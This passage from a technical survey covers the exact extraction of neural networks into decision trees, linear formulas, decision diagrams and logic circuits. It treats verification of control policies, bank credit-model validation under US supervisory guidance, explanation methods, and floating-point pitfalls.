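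Even with an exact copy of the controller, the analysis of the whole loop isn't exact, because it also approximates the laws of motion. MountainCar's equations use a cosine for the slope of the hill, and Chang and colleagues bound that cosine between two straight lines. The true curve lies between the lines, so an UNSAT answer remains valid, but a SAT answer could be a false alarm because the violation might depend on a slope that the hill doesn't have.

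### Which results belong to which method

| Method | Task | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | MountainCar, one hidden unit | Varied | The network exceeded 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps, its three-leaf tree beyond 64 |
| One-shot | CartPole, all controllers | Varied | Networks and trees all exceeded 60,000 seconds beyond 10 steps |
| Recursive | MountainCar, several controllers | 200 | Trees up to 21 times faster |
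| Recursive | CartPole, several controllers | 25 | Trees up to 2 times faster |

The headline figures of 21 and 2 are the best results in each group of controllers, and both come from recursive analysis. The tree's advantage grew with the number of network layers. Chang and colleagues report conversion times separately, and conversion can add as much as a minute to the time for checking each tree.

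The one-shot results are much less encouraging. The tree that took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) had only three leaves. Over 64 steps, three leaves still allow 3⁶⁴ sequences, or about 3 × 10³⁰. The solver can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the number of steps has clearly become a bigger obstacle than the network.

The recursive analysis covers a whole attempt at the standard MountainCar task, which ends after 200 steps. For CartPole, the analysis covers only the first 25 steps of an episode that can last 500.

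### Why a tree is easier to check

Chang and colleagues need an extra variable z, for the output of the hidden unit, to describe the one-unit network to a solver. The formula includes the either/or condition for a ReLU and further conditions that link z to the action. The formula for the tree has no z and only requires the action to be "right" if the velocity exceeds 0.001 and "left" otherwise.

Every test in the decision tree applies directly to the inputs, so the solver needs no variables for hidden units. This makes little difference for a network with one hidden unit, but a network with two layers of 32 units has 64 such variables, each with its own either/or condition, and the solver needs a new set for every time step it considers.

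A specification about a single decision is easy to check on the tree. Suppose the one-unit controller must never push left when the velocity is above 0.01. For each leaf that outputs "left", the auditor uses a linear program to check whether any input satisfies the leaf's conditions and has a velocity above 0.01. The two "left" leaves cover velocities up to zero and from zero to 0.001, so the specification holds. One linear program per leaf is enough for any specification whose inputs form a box.

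In a control loop, the tree shows which actions are possible in the current rectangle. If the velocity lies between −0.002 and 0.003, the rectangle overlaps all three leaves, and the analysis has to follow pushes to both the left and the right. With a velocity between 0.002 and 0.003, the rectangle overlaps only one leaf, which leaves only the push to the right to follow.

Converting the network to a tree still involves the hard part of the problem, which is deciding which combinations of on and off units are possible. A solver working on the network has to do this too, but the conversion does it for the entire input space. If the resulting tree has a billion leaves, solving a billion linear programs may be no easier than solving the original problem. But the controller is the same at every time step, so one conversion can be reused for all 200 steps and any further specifications, which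 is not possible with a single ACAS Xu query.

### Would the speed-up survive a specialized verifier?

Chang and colleagues used their own solver, which combines Z3, a general-purpose program for logical formulas, with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. Using the same solver for both the networks and the trees makes the comparison even-handed, but general solvers are a weak choice for networks because specialized verifiers use branch and bound to avoid much of the case splitting. Chang and colleagues leave more extensive comparisons with state-of-the-art verification tools to future work.

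The speed-up for a single specification would probably shrink or disappear if specialized methods verified both the network and the tree. MountainCar's starting interval is so narrow that few units can switch between active and inactive within it, and bounds would immediately determine the state of the others. The network with two layers of 64 is also small, with 128 units and only two inputs, and the best verifiers solve ACAS Xu instances with 300 units in seconds. The tree would gain less from specialized methods because the conversion has already determined the units' states.

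A rough calculation suggests that converting the policy to a tree might save time mainly when there are many specifications to check. A verifier could handle each MountainCar step by checking, for each of the three actions, whether the policy could choose it anywhere in the current rectangle. That makes 600 queries over 200 steps. If each query took a tenth of a second, the total would be one minute, and the conversion also takes at most one minute. An auditor with one specification would then have little reason to build the tree. With 50 specifications, the verifier would need 50 minutes, while the tree would need one conversion and 50 faster checks. Rectangles that grow over time would slow both methods, because more units could switch inside them and they would overlap more leaves of the tree.

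A fair experiment would separate the effect of the tree from the effect of the solver. In *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani propose an algorithm that accepts both ReLU networks and trees with linear tests, for systems whose laws of motion are linear within each of several regions. Running a controller and its exact tree through this algorithm, then running the same controller through a specialized verifier, would show how much of the factor of 21 comes from the tree. The tree had a smaller advantage on CartPole, where with four inputs it was at most twice as fast even against a general solver.

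## Credit and other tabular classifiers

The controllers in the previous section had two or four inputs. A loan-approval model may have several dozen, so a complete tree can be extracted only from very small networks. Developers often extract only the regions that contain examples from a data set. Whether that is enough depends on what an auditor has to show. Banks are a useful test case because US supervisors have published guidance on validating bank models since 2011.

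### The formulas inside a lending model

Sudjianto and colleagues, two of whom worked at the bank Wells Fargo, developed a toolkit called Aletheia that runs every training example through the network, records its activation pattern and works out the linear formula for each distinct pattern. For each pattern's region, it also counts the examples and measures how well the formula predicts outcomes, both inside the region and across the whole data set.

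In their main case, a network with two hidden layers of five units each used 55 features of the loan, the borrower and the economy to predict which home loans would default. The training loans produced 62 of the network's 1,024 conceivable patterns.

A validator can start by checking the signs of the coefficients. Lenders expect the risk of default to fall as the borrower's credit score rises, and to increase with the loan-to-value ratio, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Sudjianto and colleagues plotted the formulas and found both patterns.

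If the coefficient of the credit score is negative in every region, a higher credit score can never raise the predicted risk, because the network's output is continuous. But the list omits regions that no training loan reached, and one of those might have a positive coefficient. The traversal method from the section on collision avoidance could find any such region in a chosen box, since it visits every region there.

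How much the list misses depends heavily on the network. The Good-Turing method roughly estimates the share of new examples that will land in a region with no training examples, using the share of training examples that are alone in their region. In the home-loan case, at most 14 of about 6,570 training loans were alone, so about 0.2% of similar new loans should fall outside the list.

The result is very different for a larger network. Sudjianto and colleagues also trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units, using public data on 9,871 home equity credit lines with 35 features each. Their list has 7,423 exact formulas for roughly 7,900 training examples, so at least 6,900 of the formulas each cover only one example. The same estimate suggests that the list would have no formula for about 88% or more of new applicants.

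### Merging regions

Sudjianto and colleagues regard these tiny regions as a sign that the network is larger than its task requires. In 98.2% of the regions in the credit-line example, there was either one applicant or only one kind of outcome, which makes the formula there unreliable as a guide to risk. Aletheia merges regions as follows:

1. Find the center of each region by averaging its training examples.
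2. Group regions that have similar formulas and nearby centers.
3. Attach any group with few examples (fewer than 30, for instance) to the nearest larger group.
4. Fit a new linear model to the examples in each group.

For the home loans, this reduced 62 regions to three groups, few enough for a validator to discuss with a lending officer. The largest group contains about 85% of the loans, a mixture of defaults and repayments, and its most important features are the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. In the second group, 90% of the loans defaulted, and the most important feature is whether the borrower was already behind on payments. In the third, about 15% defaulted, and the most important feature is whether the loan was made before or after the financial crisis.

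The merged model also predicted slightly better, with an AUC of 0.839 on test data, compared with 0.832 for the network. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.) For the credit lines, merging left an average of 1.55 groups over 100 repetitions, with an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the network. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that logistic regression, a much simpler model, is sufficient for those data. This may be the most useful possible result of an extraction for a bank, because the bank could then replace the network with logistic regression.

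But the fourth step gives up exactness. The refitted formulas are a new model, and if the bank keeps using the network, they are only a surrogate for it. If the bank uses the merged model instead, it still needs the original network to find each loan's pattern, along with a table that assigns the 62 patterns to three groups. The refitted formulas may give different predictions where two groups meet, so a tiny change in one feature could move a loan into another group and make its predicted risk jump, which can't happen in a ReLU network.

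Sudjianto and colleagues also calculate p-values and confidence intervals for the merged coefficients. They use the same data to form the groups and to test the coefficients within them, which tends to make the results look more certain than they are.

### What US supervisors ask for

For fifteen years, banks followed supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with a shorter document, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The parallel notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdraws 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Orrick, notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old framework.

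The basic structure of validation has survived. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, describe three components under the old guidance, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps them:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense.
- **Outcomes analysis:** how the model's outputs compare with what actually happened.
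- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change.

Extracted formulas mainly help assess a model's conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that a theoretical evaluation may be impractical for some models, and they mention "interpretability measures" and comparisons with other models as alternatives. They don't require an explanation to be exact or to cover every possible input. A list of formulas for the regions where real borrowers fall could therefore be good evidence, but a well-tested surrogate could be too.

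Exactness helps in particular with what the agencies call effective challenge, in which independent experts question a model and have enough standing to get it changed. Those experts can recompute any formula from the network's weights, so they don't have to rely on an explanation method that the developers chose. A bank could also monitor its applicants by tracking the share of new ones who fall in regions that aren't on the list. For a network like the one for home loans, that share should be close to zero, so a rise would be an early sign that the applicants had changed.

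The guidance is much less strict than the aviation rules described earlier. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act on unsafe practices. It covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it is unclear how supervisors would treat a small classifier that screens prompts for a bank's chatbot. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

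### Building the whole tree

Nguyen and colleagues developed a converter, EC-DT, that doesn't depend on data. It builds a tree with a test for every hidden unit on every branch, turns each path into a rule and discards the rules whose conditions contradict one another. The remaining rules cover every input. On 18 data sets and two control tasks, their outputs matched the network's 100% of the time.

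The networks in those tests had only ten hidden units each. On a larger data set from particle physics, EC-DT took 1.94 seconds for a network with 10 units, about 34 minutes for 20 units and almost 24 days for 30 units. Ten more units multiply the time by about a thousand, which is what one would expect if each unit doubles the work. (The conversion by Chang and colleagues, described in the previous section, avoids much of this by using linear programs to skip empty branches.)

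Nguyen and colleagues also point out that explaining one decision doesn't require the whole tree. EC-DT can run a single input through the network and write out only the rule that applies to it, and this took 0.0035 seconds on average. A bank could do this for each applicant it turns down. The rule would be exact, but it would apply only to applicants in the same region of the input space.

Two years later, Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) extended the idea to convolutional networks and to simple recurrent ones, which process sequences. Monke and colleagues object that these earlier conversions either lacked an efficient implementation or left gaps in the mathematics, such as how to treat bias terms. Their proofs cover convolutional and recurrent networks with biases, but their program so far handles only fully connected ones.

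### Building only the branches that data reach

Monke and colleagues call their converter RENTT. It starts from a set of examples and works through the network layer by layer:

1. Run every example through the first hidden layer and record which units are on.
2. Create a branch for each pattern that occurs. Use the pattern to rewrite the next layer's weighted sums in terms of the original inputs, which gives the next tests.
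3. Repeat this for each later layer, adding the new on/off states to each example's pattern.
4. At the end of each branch, store the linear formula and the examples that reached it.

A comparison of RENTT with EC-DT used three small data sets: Iris, a diabetes data set and Car Evaluation, which rates cars by price, safety and similar features. For large networks, RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, while the fitted power for EC-DT was about 19. RENTT's memory use grew with a power of 1.7 to 1.9. Extrapolated to 10,000 units, RENTT would need an estimated 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

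The fitted exponent of 19 understates the difference, because EC-DT's work doubles with each added unit and no fixed power describes that growth. Doubling looks like a 19th power at about 27 units and a 69th power at 100 units, so the fitted exponent depends on the sizes of the networks tested.

EC-DT lists the rules for all inputs, while RENTT lists only those that its examples use. The 150 flowers in the Iris data can reach at most 150 leaves, no matter how many units the network has. RENTT's tree grows only mildly because the size of the data set limits it, not because the network has few regions.

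| Data set | Examples | Features | Hidden units | Nodes in RENTT's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 12 | 114 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 12 | 169 |
| Car Evaluation | 1,728 | 6 | 12 | 398 |
| Forest Cover Type | 581,012 | 54 | 96 | 7,638,684 |

A full tree for 12 units would have 8,191 nodes, but RENTT leaves out the empty branches, which contain most of them. Some of these branches are impossible, while others have no examples in the data set, and RENTT does not distinguish between the two.

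### What a missing branch can hide

The two-input filter from the first section shows why this matters. Its unit h₁ is on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and h₂ is on when x₁ exceeds x₂. If RENTT receives the examples (0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8), they reach three of the four on/off patterns. They miss the pattern with both units on, which is one of only two in which the filter can block.

Now suppose that the filter must block whenever x₁ is at least 0.9 and x₂ is at least 0.4. An auditor checks the three leaves of the tree:

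- In the two leaves where h₁ is off, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. The specification applies only when the sum is at least 1.3, so it covers no inputs in these leaves.
- In the third leaf, x₁ is at most x₂. If x₁ is at least 0.9, then x₂ is too, so their sum is at least 1.8. The filter blocks whenever the sum exceeds 1.25, so it always blocks here.

Every leaf passes, but the filter violates the specification, for example at (1, 0.4). It fails on about 19% of the inputs that the specification covers, and all of these failures are in the branch that RENTT never built. Although the tree matches the network on every example, a proof based on the tree would be wrong.

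Comparing the tree's accuracy with the network's would not expose this problem. Monke and colleagues report identical accuracy for both on every classification data set, but they built the trees from "training and testing data", so no test example could have reached a missing branch.

Monke and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and offer two remedies. A program could add a path whenever a new input needs one, but it would have to keep the original network in memory, so the tree could no longer replace the network. This also works only for inputs that have already arrived, which doesn't help an auditor who must approve the component in advance. Alternatively, the converter could remove only the branches that no input can reach. The tree would then be exact for unseen inputs too, but Monke and colleagues expect this to increase memory use and running time significantly. It would also bring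 back the growth in the number of regions that RENTT was designed to avoid.

Completing the tree only where the specification applies takes less computation. Wherever a node lacks a branch, a linear program can determine whether any input covered by the specification would take that branch. In the example, h₁ is always on for those inputs, so the auditor needs only two leaves, one with h₂ on and one with h₂ off. RENTT has already built one of them, and one linear program would show that the other is missing. With many inputs and a broad specification, however, this becomes the same search that verifiers perform.

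Some data sets contain every possible input. The six features in Car Evaluation have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 possible values, and the data set contains each of the 1,728 combinations once. A tree built from all 1,728 examples is therefore exact for every car that those features can describe. The same would be true of a credit model with a few yes/no questions and short lists of categories, but a single continuous input, such as income, usually rules this out.

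### Can anyone read the result?

An exact rule can be hard to read even when it has only three inputs. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to recognize skin from the amounts of red, green and blue in part of an image. A conventional decision tree trained to imitate the network gave this rule: if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231, the image shows skin. One of the exact rules from EC-DT has 11 conditions, each combining all three colors, such as −0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23.

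The exact rule sets were sometimes shorter than the conventional trees. For skin recognition, the conventional trees had about 48 rules on average and agreed with the network 92% of the time, while EC-DT needed about 29 rules. For a simulated task in which a dog herds sheep toward a target, the conventional trees had 1,098 rules and 93% agreement, compared with 282 exact rules. Conventional trees need many small steps to approximate a slanted border that an oblique test can follow directly. However, the individual exact rules are harder to read.

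To make the rules easier to follow, Nguyen and colleagues drew them as maps. They fixed the amount of red and colored in the combinations of blue and green that the network would classify as skin. This works well with two or three inputs, but in the credit-line example each region has up to 160 conditions, counting redundant ones, with 35 coefficients each, or 5,600 coefficients in total. The formula inside the region has only 35 coefficients and a constant, which is probably why Aletheia plots the formulas and not the borders. A validator can read how the network treats applicants in a given region but will struggle to see which applicants fall in it.

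There is little direct evidence on how large a tree or rule set people can follow. Nguyen and colleagues counted rules and conditions and left tests with people to future work. Monke and colleagues did not run a user study either, and they cite a 2025 paper by Suh and coauthors titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. A useful experiment would give validators a network with a known fault, such as a coefficient with the wrong sign for some borrowers, and compare how often they find it using exact rules, a surrogate or the network alone.

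### Exact attributions, LIME and SHAP

Because the trees are too complex to read, Monke and colleagues summarize them by how much each input matters. For a given example, they use the formula for its region to calculate each input's effect, which is its coefficient, and its contribution, which is the coefficient multiplied by the input's value. The contributions and the formula's constant add up exactly to the network's score.

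They compared these numbers with three common explanation methods that only query a model's outputs. LIME fits a simple model to artificial examples near the one it explains. SHAP takes the difference between the output and an average output and divides it among the inputs, using a concept from game theory. BreakDown fixes the inputs to the example's values one after another and records how the average output changes.

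All three differed greatly from the exact contributions. The gap was about 150% to 550% of the typical size of the attributions on the regression data sets, and about 1,700% to more than 10,000% on the classification data sets. Monke and colleagues conclude that the common methods fail to reproduce the known correct explanations.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the methods measure different things. For example, one test function is the absolute value of x. At x = 0.8, the exact formula has a slope of 1 and a constant of 0, so x contributes 0.8. SHAP starts from the average output of 0.5 and attributes the remaining 0.3 to x. Both explanations add up to 0.8. Monke and colleagues recognize that this difference in starting points accounts for most of the gap between SHAP and their method on their two simple test functions. They chose not to correct for it because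 they consider the starting point part of each method.

For classifiers, the methods' contributions may also be in different units. RENTT's contributions add up to the score before the network's last step, which turns scores into probabilities. If the other methods explained the probabilities, which can't exceed 1, their numbers would be much smaller.

The comparison of rankings is more informative because neither problem affects it in the same way. Monke and colleagues ranked the inputs by importance across each data set and compared the rankings with those from two global methods based on the same game theory as SHAP. The rankings largely agreed for Iris and both diabetes data sets, barely agreed for Car Evaluation, and tended to run in opposite directions for Forest Cover Type. A validator who relied on only one method could focus on the wrong inputs, although the disagreement alone doesn't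 show which method is wrong. The global methods measure how sensitive the output is to an input or how much the input helps prediction, and neither is the same as the average size of a contribution.

In credit decisions, the exact contribution can be less helpful than a comparison with the average applicant. Suppose an applicant's region has the risk formula 1.5 − 3c + 2v, where c is the credit score and v is the loan-to-value ratio, both scaled from 0 to 1. An applicant with the worst possible credit score has c = 0, so the exact contribution of the credit score is −3 × 0 = 0. If the average applicant has c = 0.6 and the same formula applies to both, the comparison gives the credit score a contribution of +1.8, which explains a refusal much better. The coefficient of −3 is also useful, because it shows how much a better credit score would lower the predicted risk, as long as the applicant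 stays in the same region.

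## Networks with binary units

The Car Evaluation data in the previous section covered every possible car because each feature had only three or four values. A network with n yes/no inputs also has a finite number of input combinations, 2ⁿ. If every unit outputs 0 or 1 as well, the whole classifier is a logical formula made of "and", "or" and "not", with no linear formulas or slanted borders to track. The 2²⁵⁶ combinations of 256 inputs are too many to list, but a program can sometimes compile the formula into a compact diagram that covers them all.

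### One unit, one input at a time

The units in these networks are step units. A step unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use the example of a unit with three inputs that outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Suppose this unit is a prompt filter that blocks a prompt when it outputs 1. A is 1 if the prompt names a dangerous chemical, B is 1 if the prompt asks for quantities, and C is 1 if the user is a verified researcher.

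The method needs whole-number weights. Rounding gives A + B − C ≥ 1, which happens to block exactly the same inputs. The program then reads the inputs in order and remembers only the running total:

1. It starts at 0 and reads A. The total is now 0 or 1.
2. It reads B. The total is now 0, 1 or 2. Two routes lead to 1 (A alone or B alone), and the program merges them, because only the total matters from here on.
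3. It reads C, which can only lower the total. A total of 0 can never reach 1, so the answer is "allow". A total of 2 stays at 1 or above, so the answer is "block". A total of 1 means "block" if C is 0 and "allow" if C is 1.

The result is a decision diagram, which is a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. It has four tests, one of A, two of B and one of C. A tree would need five tests because it would have to test C on two separate branches. The filter blocks a verified researcher only if the prompt raises both flags, and blocks anyone else if it raises either.

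Merging can save far more than one test. An ordinary tree for the parity of 20 bits needs 1,048,576 leaves, as an earlier section showed. A decision diagram needs just 39 tests, because it only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

For a unit with n inputs, the size of the diagram is at most of order n × W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. With 256 inputs and two-digit weights, this bound is about 6.5 million. An older method by Chan and Darwiche works without rounding, but its bound is of order 2^(n/2), or about 3 × 10³⁸ for 256 inputs. Each extra digit of precision multiplies W, and therefore the first bound, by ten. Computer scientists call a method with such a bound pseudo-polynomial, because the bound is polynomial in the value of the numbers but exponential in the number of digits.

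Shi and colleagues tested this on single units that distinguish a handwritten 0 from a 1 using 256 pixels. The average accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Two digits seem to be enough for this task, but the rounded unit is a slightly different classifier from the original, so the diagram is exact only if the developer deploys the rounded unit.

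The order in which the program reads the inputs also affects the size of the diagram, and n inputs have n! possible orders. *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) describes a method that avoids searching through these orders by choosing one input at a time as the diagram grows. The diagrams are small when no combination of input values brings the unit's weighted sum close to its threshold. However, the method must check all 2ⁿ combinations, so it suits units with only a few inputs.

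### The digit-recognition study

To compile a whole network, Shi and colleagues turn each unit into a small logical circuit and connect the circuits the same way the units are connected. The resulting circuit reproduces the network exactly but is not easy to analyze, so they compile it again into a sentential decision diagram, a generalization of the decision diagram that is often much smaller. The program builds this diagram by combining two parts at a time. Each step takes time proportional to the product of the two parts' sizes, so a long series of steps can still take exponential time.

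Their study used black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 16 by 16 pixels each. The networks had 49 units that each read a 3-by-3 patch of the image, nine units that each read four of those, and one output unit. Although each image had 256 pixels, no unit had more than nine inputs, so the older method could compile every unit without rounding. The researchers trained the networks with smooth S-shaped units, then replaced these with step units.

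A network that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1 had an accuracy of 98.74%, and its compiled circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. The circuit showed that for one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough to fix the decision, whatever the other 253 pixels were. Shi and colleagues filled in those other pixels to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0.

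They also trained two networks with the same design but different random starting weights to distinguish 1 from 2. Robustness here means the smallest number of pixel flips that changes the decision.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the compiled circuit | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
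| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

An auditor who looked only at accuracy would see little difference between these networks. The most striking difference in robustness, 11.77 against 3.62, is between averages over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, almost all of which look like random noise. Tang and colleagues think this average has little practical meaning. The test images are a better guide and show a smaller gap in the same direction. An auditor could also measure robustness on test images without compiling anything, by running a solver on one image at a time.

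### What a compiled network makes cheap

If an auditor uses a verifier to check whether the three-input filter can block a verified researcher, the verifier returns SAT with the input (1, 1, 1) and stops. The auditor can use the diagram to answer several harder questions in one pass.

An auditor can count the inputs that the filter blocks by working upward from the last test. Half of the inputs that reach the test of C lead to "block". If A is 0, the test of B leads to "allow" or to the test of C, so the blocked share is (0 + ½)/2 = ¼. If A is 1, the test of B leads to the test of C or to "block", so the share is (½ + 1)/2 = ¾. The average of these is ½, so the filter blocks four of the eight inputs. This takes one calculation per test, however many inputs the diagram covers. To count failures, the auditor first combines the diagram with a diagram for the specification.

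**Finding the features that fix a decision.** The filter blocks (1, 1, 0), an unverified user whose prompt raises both flags. Any two of these three features guarantee the decision, but no single one does. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes how to derive such sets from a formula that gives the complete reason for a decision. The same formula also yields the smallest changes that would reverse the decision. A program can compute the formula from a decision diagram in time proportional to the diagram's size, but the result may be too complex for people to read.

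**Comparing versions.** Two diagrams that read the inputs in the same order and contain no redundant tests are identical exactly when their classifiers always agree. Suppose retraining lowers the weight of B from 0.95 to 0.40. The new filter blocks only unverified users who name a dangerous chemical. Combining the two diagrams shows that the versions disagree on two of the eight inputs, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), both of which the new version allows. A verifier could also detect the difference, but it would return one disagreement at a time.

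As with the trees for control policies, the difficult step, compilation, comes first and may fail. Shi and colleagues note that finding one failure is inherently easier than counting all of them, so solvers that look for a single failure can handle larger networks.

### How large the networks can be

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, compile binarized networks, in which the weights are also limited to +1 and −1. Each hidden unit's output then depends only on whether at least k of its n inputs have the value that favors activation, and the decision diagram for this condition has on the order of k × (n − k) nodes. They trained 12 networks to recognize all ten digits and allowed eight hours and 128 gigabytes of memory for each compilation.

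| Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Accuracy | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27% | All | 3 hours, 153 million nodes |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | All | Out of time |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77% | Up to 6 pixels from an image | Out of memory for all 10 images |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88% | Up to 6 pixels from an image | 4 minutes on average |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87% | Up to 6 pixels from an image | 3 hours on average, 1 of 10 images out of time |

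The largest network has 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, but its diagrams cover only the neighborhood of a chosen image. The program could not cover the full input space of a network with 64 inputs and 10 hidden units. The networks it could compile completely were too inaccurate to be useful.

The network with 784 inputs was easier than the one with 100 partly because its first layer is narrower, and Zhang and colleagues found that the number of units per layer probably matters most. Another likely reason is that flipping six pixels out of 784 barely changes a unit's sum, so fewer units can switch.

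BDD4BNN can count every input near an image that the network misclassifies. For one network with 100 inputs, about 4.1 million inputs differ from an image in at most four pixels, and the network misclassified an average of 1,829,103 of them, or about 45%. The count took 45 seconds, but a program that ran the network a million times per second would check all of these inputs in about four seconds. Compilation is much more useful for the 784-input networks. About 320 trillion images differ from a given one in at most six pixels, and checking them all at the same rate would take ten years. BDD4BNN compiled this region in four minutes for the smaller of the two networks.

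The counts also show which wrong classes the failures are assigned to. In one 784-input network, all the failures within two pixels of a particular image of a 1 were classified as a 2. A developer who can tolerate some mistakes but not others needs this information.

The main alternative is to estimate the count. Zhang and colleagues compared their program, BDD4BNN, with NPAQ, whose stated guarantee is an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time. BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster. Of the 115 estimates that NPAQ completed, 89 (about 77%) were within that range.

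### Networks built for extraction

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by designing the network so that each part is easy to extract. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023) limit each filter to at most nine binary inputs. A filter can contain several layers with real-valued weights, but its output is 0 or 1. A program runs the filter on every possible input (at most 512), records the results in a truth table and simplifies the table into a rule. The classifier then adds up the weights of the rules that apply. Extraction took 7 to 70 seconds on three data sets.

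The TT-rules system has a large version and a small one. The table compares both with GL, an existing method that learns a weighted sum of rules without a neural network.

| Data set | TT-rules, large | TT-rules, small | GL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 68.7%, 42 rules | 66.4%, 13 rules | 68.5%, 16 rules |
| Adult (income) | 85.1%, 288 rules | 84.2%, 130 rules | 85.2%, 16 rules |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 73.3%, 807 rules | 72.7%, 82 rules | 73.2%, 104 rules |

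The large version of TT-rules performs as well as ordinary neural networks or slightly worse. It ranked cases about as well as they did on Adult and HELOC, and on a hospital data set with several classes it was 58.4% accurate, against 60.3% for them. But GL is about as accurate with far fewer rules, and Benamira and colleagues concede that GL offers a better trade-off. TT-rules has a clearer advantage on genetic data with more than 20,000 features, where GL failed to produce a model. TT-rules needed 1,064 rules for one such data set and 9,472 for another.

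The rules can reveal problems that accuracy figures don't show. One rule in a model of US incomes subtracts a point if a person was born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua. Benamira and colleagues warn that the model would probably perform poorly in South America because of this rule. A lender would also have legal reasons to worry about it.

Not every step of the method is exact. To shorten the list, the program merges filters with very similar outputs, which changes some decisions. It also simplifies rules by ignoring impossible inputs, such as a person born in both the United States and the United Kingdom. If a data-entry error produced such an input, the shortened rule and the network could disagree. As with rounded weights, the developer should deploy the version the auditor examined.

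### Networks made of logic gates

In a differentiable logic-gate network, each unit reads two bits and applies one of the 16 possible logical operations to them. During training, each unit uses a weighted blend of all 16, so the usual training methods can adjust it. Afterwards, the developer fixes a single operation for each unit. The finished network is already a logical circuit, so it needs no rule extraction.

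Fixing the operations can reduce accuracy, a problem known as the discretization gap. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) is one of several recent papers on this step. The gap doesn't affect an audit of the finished circuit, but test results from before the operations were fixed don't apply to that circuit.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, checked logic gate networks for fairness with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be made true. Their fairness rule applies when two people differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. If the network's confidence is high enough for one of them, it must put both in the same class. The solver looks for a pair that breaks this rule, and a search over confidence levels finds roughly the lowest level at which no such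 pair exists.

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. Within eight hours, the solver finished the search for ethnicity on every network for four of the five data sets. On the fifth, German Credit, it ran out of time on networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Single queries on two example networks took less than ten seconds. The largest networks were about 83% accurate on the Adult data. Kresse and colleagues contrast these results with a 2023 study of conventional networks of similar accuracy on two of the same data sets. That study found unfair pairs or ran out of time, but never proved a network fair.

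The German Credit result shows that questions about these circuits can be hard to answer even though the circuits are exact and complete from the start, because each question requires a search that may take exponential time. The fairness guarantee is partial, because below the confidence level the network may treat two otherwise identical people differently. The researchers also divided each numerical feature into at most 20 ranges, and only five for German Credit, so the network can't distinguish two incomes in the same range.

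Other recent work still relies on surrogates. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) train a decision tree to imitate a conventional network for diagnosing breast cancer, then convert the tree into 14 rules. Only the conversion from tree to rules is exact. The network's accuracy was 94%, and the full rule set's was 89%.

### Rounding and the deployed program

If a network uses only whole numbers of moderate size, a computer can add them in any order without error, so the compiled diagram can match the deployed program bit for bit. However, binarized networks often include real-valued scaling constants. Zhang and colleagues fold these into a whole-number threshold for each hidden unit. A program that kept the original constants could give a different answer when a sum falls almost exactly on the threshold.

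Networks with real-valued weights normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

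Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They ran a complete verifier on image classifiers and looked for brightness-adjusted images where the proof had almost no margin. For some of these images, the verifier had proved that no small change could alter the classification, yet the running program classified a slightly changed version differently. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported similar failures for unaltered test images.

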